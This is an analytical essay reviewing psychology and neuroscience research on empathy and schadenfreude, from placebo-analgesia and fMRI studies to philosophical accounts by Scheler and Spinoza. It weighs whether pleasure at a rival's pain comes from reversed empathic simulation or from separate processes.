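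Rütgen, Seidel and colleagues (2015), in *Placebo analgesia and its opioidergic regulation*, gave about half of their student volunteers an inactive pill and told them it was an expensive, highly effective painkiller. To make this convincing, they then secretly weakened the shocks for a few trials. They returned the shocks to full strength for the main experiment. Participants received some shocks themselves and believed that others went to a second volunteer, who they knew had taken no pill. She was actually working with the experimenters and received no shocks. Participants saw photographs of her face looking pained or neutral.

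The analysis covered 102 people. Those who had taken the pill rated their own pain 0.79 standard deviations lower than the control group did, the other volunteer's pain 0.52 lower, and their own discomfort at watching her 0.44 lower. Activity in the anterior insula and midcingulate was also lower, by 0.46 for their own shocks and 0.40 for hers.

In a second experiment, with 50 students, everyone got the fake painkiller and half also got naltrexone, a drug that blocks the receptors for the body's own opioids. Placebo pain relief depends partly on those opioids. Naltrexone undid both the pain relief and the loss of empathy. Compared with the other half, the naltrexone group rated their own pain 0.62 higher, the other person's pain 0.70 higher, and their discomfort at watching 0.63 higher.

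This is much better evidence than overlapping scans, but simulation isn't the only explanation. A student who finds the shocks mild might conclude that they aren't so bad for the other volunteer either, and so be less upset. She would be using her own experience to judge the other person's pain, without necessarily simulating it. Naltrexone doesn't rule this out, because restoring her own pain would also change her judgment of the other volunteer's. Rütgen and colleagues allow that its effect on empathy could be indirect.

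A smaller problem with the comparison is that the two groups may have differed in suggestibility as well as in treatment. The researchers left out ten people on whom the fake painkiller hadn't worked, but they had no way to leave out the corresponding people in the control group, which took no pill.

Placebo pain relief also seems to affect how much people help others in pain. In *Placebo Analgesia Reduces Costly Prosocial Helping to Lower Another Person's Pain*, 45 people with placebo pain relief and 45 controls could reduce someone else's pain by making a physical effort. The placebo group put in less effort and, at the lowest level of help, chose to help less often.

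Braunstein, Rütgen and Lamm (2026), in *Shared effects of the opioid antagonist naltrexone on first-hand and empathic pain*, gave 35 people naltrexone in one session and a placebo in another. They tried to remove the influence of participants' expectations by describing both as contrast agents for the scanner. They predicted that naltrexone would increase people's own pain and, with it, their empathy. Instead, ratings of their own pain fell by 0.43 standard deviations and ratings of discomfort at the other person's pain fell by 0.36. Estimates of how much pain the other person was in didn't change significantly.

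If the shared-representations account is right, people's own pain and their empathy should change together, and they did. Discomfort also fell without a clear change in the estimates, whereas the estimates would be expected to change first if people were using their own pain as a yardstick. But nobody had predicted this direction, naltrexone had no effect on how people coped with cold water, and the result for discomfort was only just significant (p = 0.043) without correction for the number of tests. I would not put much weight on these findings, though they are consistent with the earlier work.

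The more serious worry is that, as Braunstein and colleagues say, the placebo studies they build on all come from their own laboratory and have yet to be independently replicated. *ERP Indicators of Self-Pain and Other Pain Reductions due to Placebo Analgesia* does link a response to placebos with reductions in both kinds of pain. The Vienna group has also reported a limit to the effect. In *Placebo Analgesia Does Not Reduce Empathy for Naturalistic Depictions of Others' Pain*, Hartmann, Riva and colleagues (2021) found no reduction in empathy specific to the body part where the placebo had relieved pain, as one would expect if people share the unpleasantness of pain but not its location.

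Real painkillers ought to help settle whether we use our own feelings to represent another's. Braunstein and colleagues cite an earlier finding that acetaminophen (paracetamol) reduced empathy for pain. But Vojcek, Robbins and colleagues found no significant overall difference in how 127 people responded to pictures of painful situations after taking either 1,000 milligrams of the drug or sugar (*The Effect of Acetaminophen on Cognitive and Emotional Pain Empathy*, conference poster, 2025). Men who took the drug did see less pain in the pictures than men who took sugar, but this result came from a further analysis after the main comparison found no significant difference.

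Evidence from patients is mixed. People born unable to feel pain have blunted responses to the pain of others, according to *The Anatomy of Suffering*, which implies that they still respond somewhat. Rütgen and colleagues cite patients with damage to the anterior insula who showed less empathy for pain. But *Expanding Simulation Models of Emotional Understanding* describes a man who had lost the insula on both sides of his brain and still reported both pain and compassion, so the insula can't be the only place where these feelings arise.

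The dispute remains open. *Individual differences in vicarious pain as a shift in the self–other boundary* (2025) describes a former consensus in favour of shared representations that is now challenged from two sides. Some researchers think the common activity reflects arousal or negative feeling in general, and others think no shared representation of pain exists. On the evidence here, the first challenge seems about right and the second too strong. People probably do represent another's displeasure partly with processes that serve their own, but the shared part is small in the scans and not specific to pain. Recordings from single neurons in rats matter because neither fMRI nor pills can show whether the same neurons are involved.

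### Whether cruelty requires sharing

These experiments all involved friends, strangers or pictures, so they don't show that people who enjoy someone's pain represent it in the same way. According to an old philosophical argument, they must at least be aware of the pain.

In *The nature of sympathy* (English edition 1954), the German philosopher Max Scheler distinguishes cruelty from brutality. A brutal person disregards what his victim feels, while a cruel person enjoys the victim's suffering. He can't enjoy it unless he grasps that the victim is suffering, so cruelty is not a kind of insensitivity.

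This seems right, but Scheler distinguishes grasping another's feeling from sharing it. He says one can see a yelling child's face as an expression of pain or hunger without pitying the child. He also distinguishes being told about someone's suffering, judging it to be a fact, and having the other person's experience in what he calls a "reproduced" form. He says even the last doesn't bring fellow-feeling with it.

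"Reproduced" experience is close to empathic simulation. Scheler thus allows for what sign reversal requires, a person who vividly represents another's pain and isn't sorry about it. But his argument about cruelty doesn't show that the cruel person needs such vivid awareness. Suppose a woman hears that the man who swindled her spent the night in agony with a kidney stone. She has never had one and has little idea what it is like, yet simply knowing that he was in agony may be enough to delight her.

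Some torturers aren't satisfied with knowing that their victim is in pain. They want to see the face and hear the screams, and a defender of simulation could cite this in reply. But someone who didn't simulate the pain could also want to hear a scream, either because it is good evidence that the pain is real or because it proves the torturer's power over the victim.

Sign reversal rules out "sharing" in the sense of actually suffering along with the victim. If simulating the victim's pain hurt a gloater the way his own pain does, he would have a reason to stop. The simulated pain has to become pleasant before it affects him as a reward.

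In a recent experiment reported by Science in Poland, participants smiled more when an opponent who had provoked them reacted with pain to a loud noise than when he stayed calm. When the opponent had not provoked them, they tended to show displeasure at his pain. The researcher Dyduch-Hazar concluded that perceiving the rival's suffering was the key to the satisfaction. This fits sign reversal. However, an opponent who stays calm has also escaped his punishment, and *The psychology of schadenfreude* (Petrova, 2026) describes seeing someone as a wrongdoer as a primary trigger of the pleasure. Participants may therefore have smiled because he got what he deserved, which would require them to perceive his pain but not to simulate it.

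### The experiment nobody has run

The placebo method could separate perceiving another's pain from simulating it, but no published study appears to have dulled people's own pain and then measured their pleasure at a rival's pain. The closest work, described in Science Trends' *Harming your rivals is not only satisfying but also suppresses physical pain*, examines the reverse effect, whether retaliating against a rival group reduces one's own pain.

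The experiment would combine two existing designs. An opponent first provokes each participant with loud noises, while a second person does not. Half the participants then receive a convincing fake painkiller. Each participant watches both people get shocks that have no bearing on who wins, and rates how pleasant or unpleasant it is to watch. The experimenters also record activity in the muscles used in smiling and frowning, since people may not admit that they enjoyed it.

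In the Vienna experiments, the fake painkiller also lowered people's estimates of the other person's pain. If that happened here, participants might gloat less because they thought the rival had suffered less, which every account could explain. The experimenters therefore need to show both groups the same pain rating, such as 6 out of 7, and say it came from the rival himself. Both groups would then believe the same thing about how much it hurt, and should differ only in how they simulate the pain.

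The predictions come from the first section's formula, reward = *w* × *f* + *b*, where *f* is the simulated pain, *w* is its weight, and *b* is whatever else the event is worth. Suppose the painkiller weakens the simulated pain, changing *f* from −4 to −3. The values of *w* and *b* below are only illustrations.

| Account | Values for the rival | Reward without painkiller | Reward with painkiller | Gloating |
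|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sign reversal | *w* = −1, *b* = 0 | +4 | +3 | Falls |
| Suppression plus separate reward | *w* = 0, *b* = +2 | +2 | +2 | Stays the same |
| Competing responses | *w* = +0.5, *b* = +3 | +1 | +1.5 | Rises |
| Appraisal without simulation | *w* = 0, *b* = +2 | +2 | +2 | Stays the same |

The experiment couldn't separate suppression from appraisal. If suppression were incomplete, gloating would rise slightly, as it does for competing responses. But only sign reversal predicts that gloating would fall, so the experiment would be a good test of the single-process hypothesis in particular.

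A fall in schadenfreude would be convincing only if the painkiller hadn't dulled pleasure generally, which it might have. Ohio University's *OHIO study* (2019) reports an experiment in which Dominik Mischkowski gave 114 people either acetaminophen or a placebo and found that the drug reduced their empathy with other people's good experiences. Rütgen and colleagues also warn that placebos can alter emotions other than pain. Participants should therefore also rate their pleasure at something that doesn't involve another person's misfortune, such as winning a little money.

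If the painkiller didn't change participants' pleasure at the rival's pain, Byrnes could reply, as he did about the person who saw no faces for months, that learned associations may change too slowly for an hour of pain relief to matter. Participants' reactions to the second person, who provoked nobody, would test this reply. If the painkiller made them less distressed by her pain but left their pleasure at the rival's pain unchanged, the reply would fail, because the drug would evidently have affected whatever they use to represent another's displeasure.

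The study would have to be larger than earlier ones. The Vienna experiment had about 50 people in each group. If the effect on gloating were as big as the placebo's effect on discomfort in that experiment (0.44 standard deviations), researchers would need about 80 people per group for an 80% chance of detecting it. If the effect were half as big, they would need more than 300 per group.

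## What makes someone a friend or a rival

In the formula r = *a* × *f* × *p*, the friend-enemy value *f* determines whether the observer feels good or bad about another person's apparent pleasure or displeasure (*p*), and the observer's arousal (*a*) scales the reaction. The sign-reversal account is incomplete without an explanation of where *f* comes from, and it fails if no single value can fill all the roles it gives *f*.

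### Learning from good and bad outcomes

In *Neuroscience of human social instincts*, Byrnes suggests that if you feel good while thinking of someone, the value probably moves a little towards "friend", and if you feel bad, perhaps towards "enemy". The feeling needn't have a social cause. Someone who feeds you when you are hungry becomes pleasant to think about, as a favourite sweater might, and starts to seem like a friend. Byrnes calls this "just one factor among many" and attributes the others to innate circuits he doesn't describe. He has since said he is "a bit hazy on the details" of how the brain calculates and updates the value.

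Short-term predictors would extend the value to new people. If a stranger resembles people who have made your life better, he may feel like a friend before he has done anything for you.

Byrnes also thinks we learn to treat other people's compassion as a clue to how they will treat us. Someone who can't bear to see you in trouble will probably help, while someone who stays relaxed may not care, or may even take advantage. But you can only learn this about someone by watching them around a person who needs help. Byrnes uses this to explain why people who do a little about a problem often get more blame than people who do nothing. A woman who chats with a homeless man and then goes home has shown that his suffering doesn't overwhelm her, while we haven't seen how her neighbour, who never met him, would react.

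The rule about good and bad feelings implies, oddly, that a friend who suffers for months should gradually become less of a friend, because sympathy is itself a bad feeling that coincides with thinking about him. Suppose that each reward or punishment changes a person's value by a tenth of the size of that reward or punishment. With *a* = 0.5 and *p* = −0.6, a friend at +0.8 causes a punishment of −0.24, and his value falls to 0.776. After twenty such occasions it is about 0.44. It never drops below zero, because the punishment shrinks along with the value. An enemy's negative value rises towards zero when he is in the same pain, since each sight of his suffering is pleasant. Another person's happiness moves his value away from zero, so friends become dearer and enemies more hated.

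Some of this is believable. Byrnes suggests that when a man who has hurt you visibly suffers for it, your satisfaction helps move him back towards "friend". But parents don't usually love a child less with each illness. Either love and other drives outweigh the drift, or the value doesn't learn from rewards it helped cause.

### Rivals made in a few minutes

Learning from outcomes takes time, but people can become rivals almost at once. In *Their pain gives us pleasure*, Cikara, Bruneau and colleagues (2014) created rivalries online between people who had never harmed each other. In the first of five experiments, participants answered five personality questions and were then told that they belonged to either the Eagles or the Rattlers, though the assignment was actually random. Some read that the first team to complete 100 problem-solving tasks would win extra money. Others read that both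 teams would win it if they completed 200 tasks in total. A third group read that each team would win it by completing 100 tasks, regardless of what the other team did.

Each participant then read 16 short stories about members of the two teams. Someone sat in gum on a park bench, for example, or ate a really good sandwich. After each story, participants rated how bad and how good it made them feel, on separate scales from 0 to 1. The table gives the differences, in standard deviations, between reactions to the two teams.

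| Difference in reaction | Competing teams | Independent teams | Cooperating teams |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feeling worse about a teammate's misfortune than about the other team's | 0.79 | 0.37 | 0.12 (not significant) |
| Feeling better about a teammate's good fortune | 0.70 | 0.40 | 0.20 |
| Feeling better about the other team's misfortune (schadenfreude) | 0.62 | 0.27 | 0.11 (not significant) |
| Feeling worse about the other team's good fortune (gluckschmerz) | 0.41 | 0.06 (not significant) | 0.03 (not significant) |

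Gum on a rival's trousers doesn't help anyone win a puzzle contest, so these reactions can't come from an improved chance of winning. Participants also didn't seem to think that rivals minded their misfortunes less. Another 57 people in a competing team rated how the people in the stories felt, and their ratings didn't differ between the teams. In the formula, *p* was the same for both teams, so something else caused the difference in reactions.

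The comparison between columns is less secure. Cikara and colleagues excluded 74 people because they misremembered how the teams were related. Only two were in the competing condition, and nearly all the rest wrongly thought that their teams were competing. The exclusions therefore removed the people most inclined to see rivalry from two of the columns but not the third, which probably exaggerates the effect of competition. The mistakes also suggest that people assume two teams are rivals unless something makes them think otherwise.

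The second experiment, with 48 participants, added people who belonged to neither team. Participants reacted to them almost exactly as they did to teammates. They felt less sympathy for rivals' misfortunes than for those of unaffiliated people (by 0.57 standard deviations) and more schadenfreude (by 0.31). The gap between teammates and rivals therefore came from antipathy to the rivals rather than special concern for the team, although a sample this small could have missed some favouritism.

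Unaffiliated people got as much sympathy as teammates, which fits poorly with Byrnes's guess that the value you place on a stranger is near zero until you find some way to judge them. The value seems to start out positive, and rivalry lowers it. Independent teams attracted some antipathy without being competitors, which complicates this a little. Cikara and colleagues suggest that people trust groups less than individuals, and that participants saw the unaffiliated as individuals.

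It is doubtful that rivalry lowered the value below zero. In the published graphs, average "bad" ratings for misfortunes are above 0.4 for both teams, and average "good" ratings are below 0.4. The typical participant therefore still felt more bad than good when a rival stepped in something unpleasant, although the reactions of a minority could have flipped without showing in the averages. Cikara and colleagues describe the feelings as ambivalent, with people feeling bad and good at once. The competing-responses account predicts this, but participants moved one slider after the other and could have changed their view of the rival in between.

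Removing the threat made little difference. In two further experiments, with 45 and 49 participants, people played a one-minute word game and rated half the stories, then learned that their team had either gone ahead by 97 to 92 or won by 100 to 92. They showed the same bias in rating the remaining stories. On scales from 0 to 1, even after winning, they felt about 0.07 less bad and about 0.07 better about rivals' misfortunes than about teammates'. If a friend-enemy value produced these reactions, it evidently depended on more than whether the other side could still do harm. Cikara and colleagues allow that some other way of removing the threat might work.

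Changing how the teams looked worked better. In the last experiment, 72 people saw a diagram of red and blue dots that supposedly showed the players' "social network". Some saw each colour in its own cluster, and others saw the colours mixed. The teams were still competing, and participants identified with their own team just as much in both versions. But the gap in sympathy for misfortunes was 0.90 with the separate clusters and 0.43 with the mixed ones, and the gap in schadenfreude was 0.64 and 0.35.

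Gluckschmerz didn't follow the pattern. Its gap was 0.33 with separate clusters and 0.42 with mixed ones. If one value multiplies all four reactions, their gaps should shrink together. The exception may be due to chance, since gluckschmerz was weak throughout, but gluckschmerz was also the reaction missing from the independent teams in the first experiment.

Most of these findings could fit Byrnes's account. Over a lifetime of games and quarrels, a predictor might well have learned that people on the other team spoil things, so it could lower the value as soon as the Rattlers appear. The experiments don't show that learning, though, because the participants arrived with whatever they already knew about teams.

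### Help from the other side

To see the value being updated, experimenters need to change a participant's experience of someone and measure the effect. *How learning shapes the empathic brain* (Hein et al., 2016) reports an experiment close to this. It builds on the well-established finding that people's brains respond less to the pain of out-group members. Some participants received help from an out-group member who gave something up to provide it, while a control group received help just as often from a member of their own group.

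Help from the out-group member produced a prediction error, the difference between what a learner expected and what happened. Learning theories use this difference to explain how expectations change. The researchers found the signal in the anterior insula, and its size predicted how much participants' responses to the out-group's pain later increased. The first two helpful acts were enough to trigger the change. According to the University of Zurich, the increase was greater when the positive experience was stronger, and it extended to other members of the helper's group.

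This is the best evidence here for the kind of updating Byrnes has in mind. The control group makes it unlikely that the help merely put people in a sympathetic mood. But the study measured responses to pain in a brain region that also responds to many other things, and it did not measure pleasure. It suggests that a good experience can restore weakened sympathy. It does not show whether the same experience would turn gloating into sympathy, which would require the value to change sign.

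The design also doesn't separate two things participants may have learned from being helped, that the helper brings good outcomes and that the helper is willing to make a sacrifice for them. Under Byrnes's rule, the good outcome is enough, so a stranger who brought you luck by accident should become a friend too. An experimenter could test this by having an out-group member help sometimes by choice and sometimes by accident, with the same benefit each time.

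People's reactions to another's pain can also change without any interaction with the sufferer. *The social transmission of empathy relies on observational reinforcement learning* (Zhou, Han and colleagues, 2024) reports that watching others react with high or low empathy changed participants' own empathy ratings and how their anterior insula processed another person's pain. The University of Würzburg, where Hein now works, says that the participants were all women and that the effect appeared both in the scanner and in the laboratory. Participants may partly have been conforming to the people they watched. Either way, how much weight people give another's pain seems to depend on more than whether that person is a friend.

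### The weight on another person's payoff

Economists have a similar number for a different purpose. In *Modeling Altruism and Spitefulness in Experiments* (1998), David Levine set out a model in which people care about others' payoffs as well as their own. An altruistic person gives another's payoff a positive weight, and a spiteful person gives it a negative one. The weight also depends on how altruistic the other person seems to be. With letters changed to avoid confusion with arousal, it is:

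weight = (*g* + λ*h*) / (1 + λ)

Here *g* is one's own altruism and *h* is the other person's, both between −1 and +1. λ, between 0 and 1, measures how much the other person's altruism matters.

Suppose a mildly altruistic woman has *g* = 0.1 and λ = 0.5. For a generous colleague with *h* = 0.5, the weight is (0.1 + 0.25) / 1.5, or about 0.23, so his losing £100 is as bad for her as losing about £23 herself. For a spiteful colleague with *h* = −0.5, the weight is (0.1 − 0.25) / 1.5 = −0.1. His losing £100 is as good for her as gaining £10, and she would pay up to £10 to make it happen.

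One person can therefore be altruistic towards some people and spiteful towards others, because the sign of the weight depends on whom she is dealing with. This is very like Byrnes's switch, but Levine's weight multiplies the other person's payoff, so the woman is better off when her spiteful colleague loses £100 even if he never notices. On Byrnes's account, she enjoys his loss only if it seems to upset him, and she would be annoyed if he laughed it off.

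The two accounts also differ on what turns a friend into a rival or the reverse. In Levine's model, what someone does matters because it shows how altruistic he is, so a colleague who spills coffee on you by accident should be no less of a friend. Under Byrnes's rule, the accident still makes him a source of displeasure, so he should become slightly less of a friend. People often feel irritated with someone who hurts them by accident, which fits Byrnes's rule, but they usually forgive him once they know it was an accident, as Levine's model would suggest.

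The economic model can't distinguish between the four accounts of gloating. A weight of −0.1 summarises what the woman would choose, but she might make those choices because her colleague's displeasure pleases her, because she enjoys winning, or because she thinks he deserves to lose. Evidence that people pay to harm others likewise shows spite without identifying its cause.

### Whether one number is enough

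A single signed number leaves out differences that seem important. A man may love his brother without respecting him, or respect a competitor he can't stand. Gervais and Fessler (2016), in *On the deep structure of social affect*, argue that the mind keeps several lasting evaluations of each person, which they call attitudes. Emotions, in their account, are brief reactions to events. Emotions update attitudes, so repeated anger can leave a lasting dislike. Attitudes in turn change which emotions an event produces. Gervais and Fessler use the old word "sentiment" for the network of an attitude and its emotions.

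Love is their clearest example. Depending on what happens, someone who loves another person may feel joy, anxiety, anger or guilt as well as compassion, and love is not any one of these feelings. They describe contempt as an absence of respect that arises when someone seems ineffective or expendable. It weakens compassion, guilt and shame, and makes anger, disgust and mirth more likely. This would explain why contempt sometimes looks like hostility and sometimes like cold indifference. They cite a study in which anger gave way to contempt over several days.

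On one account, love, respect, liking, hate and fear are distinct sentiments that track different things about a relationship. A person can therefore admire an enemy, feeling strong hate and strong respect at once. The account also suggests that someone might laugh at the misfortune of a man she despises without wishing him harm, because her contempt has removed the sympathy that would stop her finding it funny. That is closer to suppressing sympathy and adding a separate reward than to turning simulated distress into pleasure.

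A weakness of the model is that a theorist with five sentiments to choose from can explain almost any reaction after the fact. In a commentary on Gervais and Fessler's article, Hruschka (2017) suggests that existing research on warmth, competence and closeness could help test the model. Gervais and Fessler reply to their critics that parsimony requires adequate explanation and accurate predictions as well as simplicity. By that standard, measuring liking and respect separately is justified if it predicts who will gloat over whom better than a single friend-to-enemy score does.

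Byrnes tries to do without the extra attitudes. He doubts that "frenemies" exist, and he answers each of the hard cases the reader raised in the comments: envy of a friend, admiration for a rival and compassion for a wounded enemy.

Byrnes handles the case of envy best. The reader cited work by Abraham Tesser and colleagues (1988), who found that when someone outperforms you at something that matters to you, the threat is greater the closer the person is. The reader wondered whether the friend-enemy value really measures someone's expected effect on your status. In that case, a friend's award could briefly make the friend a threat. Byrnes replied that envy is frustrated craving. If so, he could explain Tesser's finding by saying that a close friend's success reminds you more vividly of what you lack.

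This explanation can be tested. If envy is only craving, losing a prize to a friend should frustrate you no more than an equally vivid reminder of the prize that involves no winner, such as the cancellation of a ceremony where you expected to receive it. The reader proposed a similar test comparing people who miss out because of someone's choice, bad luck or a general shortage. Frustration should appear in all three cases, and hostility mainly in the first. Byrnes had trouble following the proposal, but either result would be evidence about his theory.

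He also concedes that feelings from different sources can combine. When a friend wins the award, the friend's joy pleases you while your own craving hurts, and the two feelings add together. If this can happen with friends, it can happen with enemies too. An envied rival's failure might please you simply because he no longer reminds you of what you lack, even if *f* never became negative.

The other two cases depend on the value switching as attention moves between aspects of a person. In the Afghan survey that the reader quoted, 63 per cent said they would help a wounded enemy combatant who had killed someone close to them, and 33 per cent said they wouldn't. Byrnes says that people can partly choose how to see such a man, and that some take pride in compassion while others take pride in viciousness. Personality, culture and circumstances also matter. That is probably true, but it doesn't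 let us predict who will say they wouldn't help.

The switching idea can still be tested. If the value follows attention, holding attention steady should reduce mixed feelings. Experimenters could ask people to spend half a minute thinking about either what they admire or what they resent in a rival, then tell them that he has been hurt. On Cikara's two scales, people who thought about his virtues should report mostly feeling bad, and people who thought about his offences should report mostly feeling good. If many in both groups still reported a good deal of each, sympathy and pleasure would seem to coexist. Byrnes worries that attention might wander, so the experimenters could also ask people where theirs had gone. If he rejected their answers too, the switching idea would no longer be testable.

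### Turning a sufferer into an enemy

Byrnes thinks the value depends on what the observer would like to be true, as well as on what other people do and which groups they belong to. A friend's suffering hurts the observer, which gives her a motive to stop seeing him as a friend.

Under the formula, coming to see a friend as an enemy looks like the most attractive way to escape sympathy. When a friend with *f* = +0.8 is in pain, the observer receives a punishment of −0.24. Looking away would raise the observer's reward only to zero, while coming to see the friend as an enemy, with *f* = −0.8, would raise it to +0.24.

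Yet people seldom turn against a friend because he is ill. Byrnes calls looking away the simplest strategy, and it is certainly easier than changing one's opinion of someone. To see a person as an enemy, an observer needs something to hold against him, such as a rude remark or an old grievance, and a good friend may not have given her anything. She may find plenty to hold against a beggar or a refugee, about whom she knows little and has perhaps heard bad things. Other people's disapproval would also discourage her more from turning against a friend they like than against a stranger they already distrust.

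If Byrnes is right about the motive, sympathy can contribute to hostility. The more someone's suffering hurts an observer, the more relief she can get by deciding that he is a bad person. She should also be more tempted to decide this when she can't help or leave, since those are the other ways to end her distress. Researchers could test this by giving some observers a way to stop a stranger's pain and others none, then asking both groups how much they like him. The observers who couldn't stop the pain should like him less, and among them the drop should be greatest for those who were most upset at the start.

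Byrnes thinks such reclassification happens in practice but offers no experiment. People might also come to like a victim less for other reasons. If they can't help him, they might decide he deserved his suffering because they want the world to seem fair, whether or not his pain upsets them.

The motive for seeing someone as an enemy also doesn't require a change of sign, since merely turning sympathy off would bring relief. A more informative test would be to show observers the stranger in worse pain after they had come to dislike him. If the value they place on his feelings had become negative, they should enjoy the worse pain more, but if their sympathy had only faded, they should hardly care.

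## What happens to shared feeling when the sufferer is a rival

When a rival is in pain, an observer's simulation of that pain could become pleasant, fade, or remain painful but be hidden by a stronger pleasure. Baruch Spinoza argued for the last possibility in the third part of his *Ethics* (1677).

### Spinoza's mixed joy

Spinoza claims in proposition 23 that someone who imagines a person he hates in pain will feel pleasure, and more pleasure the worse the pain. In proposition 27, he claims that when we imagine a being like ourselves having some emotion, and have no prior feelings about that being, we feel a similar emotion. He reasons that imagining another body changes our own, and that if the other body resembles ours, the change in ours will resemble the change in it. This is an early theory of empathic simulation, and Spinoza calls the result compassion when the emotion is painful.

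An enemy is also a being like ourselves, so both propositions apply to him. Spinoza therefore says that pleasure at an enemy's pain can "scarcely be felt unalloyed". In Proposition 47 he makes the stronger claim that such pleasure never comes without some pain of our own.

For Spinoza, the two feelings have different sources. We feel sad at an enemy's pain because the enemy resembles us. We feel glad because pain is a loss of power, so a person in pain is partly destroyed, and the mind welcomes the destruction of what it hates. This gladness doesn't require us to simulate anything. In the formula reward = *w* × *f* + *b*, his theory keeps the weight *w* on the simulated pain positive and includes the joy in *b*, along with whatever else the event is worth. His theory is therefore a version of the competing-responses account.

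Spinoza probably thinks that hatred adds a contrary emotion to the similar one that resemblance still produces. A sentence at the end of his proof of proposition 27 seems to favour sign reversal instead, since it says that if we hate the being that resembles us, we will "to that extent" have a contrary emotion and not a similar one. But he derives proposition 47 from proposition 27, and the derivation would fail if hatred turned all of the imitated sadness into joy.

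In Spinoza's theory, a gloater's pleasure can also grow with the victim's pain when the simulated pain has not become rewarding, so this growth can't be used as a test for sign reversal. Suppose that *w* is +0.5 and that hatred adds 0.75 for each unit of pain. A pain of 4 then gives −2 + 3 = +1, and a pain of 8 gives −4 + 6 = +2. The pleasure doubles with the pain, even though simulating the pain reduces the pleasure. The recent Polish experiment, in which people smiled more when an opponent who had provoked them showed pain, therefore fits Spinoza's theory as well as Byrnes's. To tell the theories apart, an experimenter has to measure the simulation as well as the pain that the observer knows about.

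### Shocks for a cheat

If Spinoza is right, signs of shared pain should persist when the sufferer is someone the observer dislikes. *Empathic neural responses are modulated by the perceived fairness of others* (Singer, Seymour and colleagues, 2006) reports a test of this prediction in 16 men and 16 women. Each participant first played a trust game with two strangers, who were really actors, for points that were later converted to money. The participant could keep ten points or send them to an actor, in which case they tripled. The actor could then send back up to ten points, which also tripled. One actor returned large amounts and the other small ones. Both men and women came to find the fair player more likeable.

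The participant then lay in a scanner with an actor on either side, and mirrors let her see all three people's hands. A coloured arrow showed who was about to get an electric shock and whether it would hurt. Each person had ten painful and ten painless trials.

When the fair player was in pain, the anterior insula and the neighbouring frontal cortex became more active in both sexes, as they did when participants were in pain themselves. The unfair player's pain produced nearly as large a response in women but no increase in men. Men, but not women, also had more activity in the left nucleus accumbens, part of the ventral striatum, when the unfair player was in pain than when the fair player was. This difference was largest in the men who most wanted revenge.

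The men's results best fit suppression plus a separate reward response. Sign reversal leaves the simulated pain intact and changes only its effect, so if the insula carries the simulation, it should have stayed active while the nucleus accumbens responded. But insula activity fell as nucleus accumbens activity rose. The results also count somewhat against Spinoza's theory, which predicts that the men would feel distress along with their pleasure. However, ten trials per man could easily be too few to detect a weak response.

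The separate reward can't have been money, since the shocks didn't affect anyone's earnings. Singer and colleagues suggest that people get satisfaction from seeing justice done, even when someone else administers it. That would put the pleasure in *b*, because the observer judges that the cheat deserves the shock.

The women disliked the unfair player but still responded to that player's pain, so dislike alone evidently doesn't stop the response or make the pain rewarding. In Byrnes's terms, their friend-enemy value for the unfair player may have dropped without falling below zero. Singer and colleagues wonder whether physical punishment suited men better than financial or psychological punishment would have, and they say that only further experiments could confirm a sex difference. They compared the sexes directly in the nucleus accumbens and found a significant difference. For the insula,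 they report a significant drop in men and no significant drop in women, which is weaker evidence that the sexes differ.

The way the researchers chose brain locations weakens the results further. They picked the spots in the insula that responded most to participants' own pain and to the fair player's, then plotted responses to the unfair player's pain at the same spots. Some of those spots will have scored high for the fair player partly by luck, so the method exaggerates any drop for the unfair player. This can't explain the whole result, because the same procedure showed hardly any drop in women.

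The other problem is that the striatal finding is a difference between two conditions. Suppose a man is upset by the fair player's shock, which lowers activity in his nucleus accumbens, but is indifferent to the unfair player's. The scan would still show more activity there for the unfair player's shock, even though he enjoyed neither. The correlation with revenge makes indifference less likely, but the men answered questions about revenge, not about how much they enjoyed the shocks.

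### A rival fan in pain

Hein and colleagues (2010) studied sporting rivalry rather than a personal grievance. Soccer fans watched a supporter of their own team and a supporter of a rival team get painful shocks, and could then reduce the other man's pain by taking some of it themselves. *The influence of group membership on the neural correlates involved in empathy*, a later study that summarises the results, reports more activity in the left anterior insula when the man in pain supported the same team, and more in the right ventral striatum when he supported the rival team.

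Activity in the insula, together with the concern that fans reported, best predicted whether they would help a fan of their own team. Activity in the nucleus accumbens, together with a low opinion of a rival fan, best predicted whether they would refuse to help him. Like the results for the men in Singer's study, this looks more like a loss of empathy plus a separate reward than like a single response that switches from negative to positive. The rival had cheated nobody, so the belief that he deserved to suffer is a less obvious source of the reward here than in the trust game. This fits Spinoza's proposition 46, which holds that a person hurt by a foreigner will come to hate the foreigner's whole nation.

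Neither study included a neutral stranger. This is a serious gap for the suppression account, which predicts that people share a rival's pain less than a stranger's. If participants just shared the pain of the fair player or the fellow fan unusually strongly, the insula would show the same difference without any suppression. The reactions to the Eagles and Rattlers suggest that rivals get less sympathy than strangers, but those were ratings of short stories, and these two experiments did not show the same effect in brain responses.

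People may also find it rewarding to harm a rival group. VCU News' *Us versus them* (2022) describes a study from David Chester's laboratory at Virginia Commonwealth University that linked harming an outgroup to activity in the brain's reward regions. The result doesn't help settle whether compassion and schadenfreude come from one process, because someone who hurts a rival may be enjoying the rival's pain, the retaliation or the victory.

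### Envy and relief

Other researchers have studied misfortunes that involve no physical pain. Takahashi and colleagues scanned volunteers while they read about fictional people (*When Your Gain Is My Pain and Your Pain Is My Gain*, 2009). Pink Tentacle's *Brain thinks your pain my gain and vice versa* (2009) reports that the volunteers were 19 male and female university students who read two stories about other students.

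In the first study, the characters differed in how much they had and in whether their advantages mattered to the reader. Readers felt the most envy, and had the most activity in the anterior cingulate cortex, when a character was better off than they were in a way that mattered to them. In the second study, the characters suffered misfortunes. Readers felt more schadenfreude, and had more activity in the striatum, when the victim was someone they had envied. Activity in the cingulate during the first study predicted activity in the ventral striatum during the second.

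A simple explanation is that the successful student displeased readers and the misfortune removed that displeasure, so the most displeased readers felt the most relief. That relief belongs in *b*. In a commentary in the same issue of *Science*, Lieberman and Eisenberger (2009) stress that our responses to such events depend mainly on how we interpret them, unlike our responses to a sprained ankle or a piece of chocolate. Their view is close to the account of appraisal without simulation. But a defender of reversal could say that envy made readers see the student as an enemy, and that stronger envy made the friend-enemy value more negative. Takahashi's design can't rule this out, because it compares envy with later pleasure and doesn't measure how far readers simulated the victim's distress.

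The correlation between the two studies also needs caution. In *Your brain on schadenfreude or not*, the science journalist Sharon Begley asked whether the researchers had made a statistical error that Ed Vul and colleagues had recently found in many imaging studies. The error is to search the brain for places where activity correlates with some measure and then report the correlation's strength in those places. With 19 people, about one voxel in a thousand will show a correlation of 0.7 or stronger by chance, and a scan covers tens of thousands of voxels. A correlation found this way may be real, but it will look stronger than it is.

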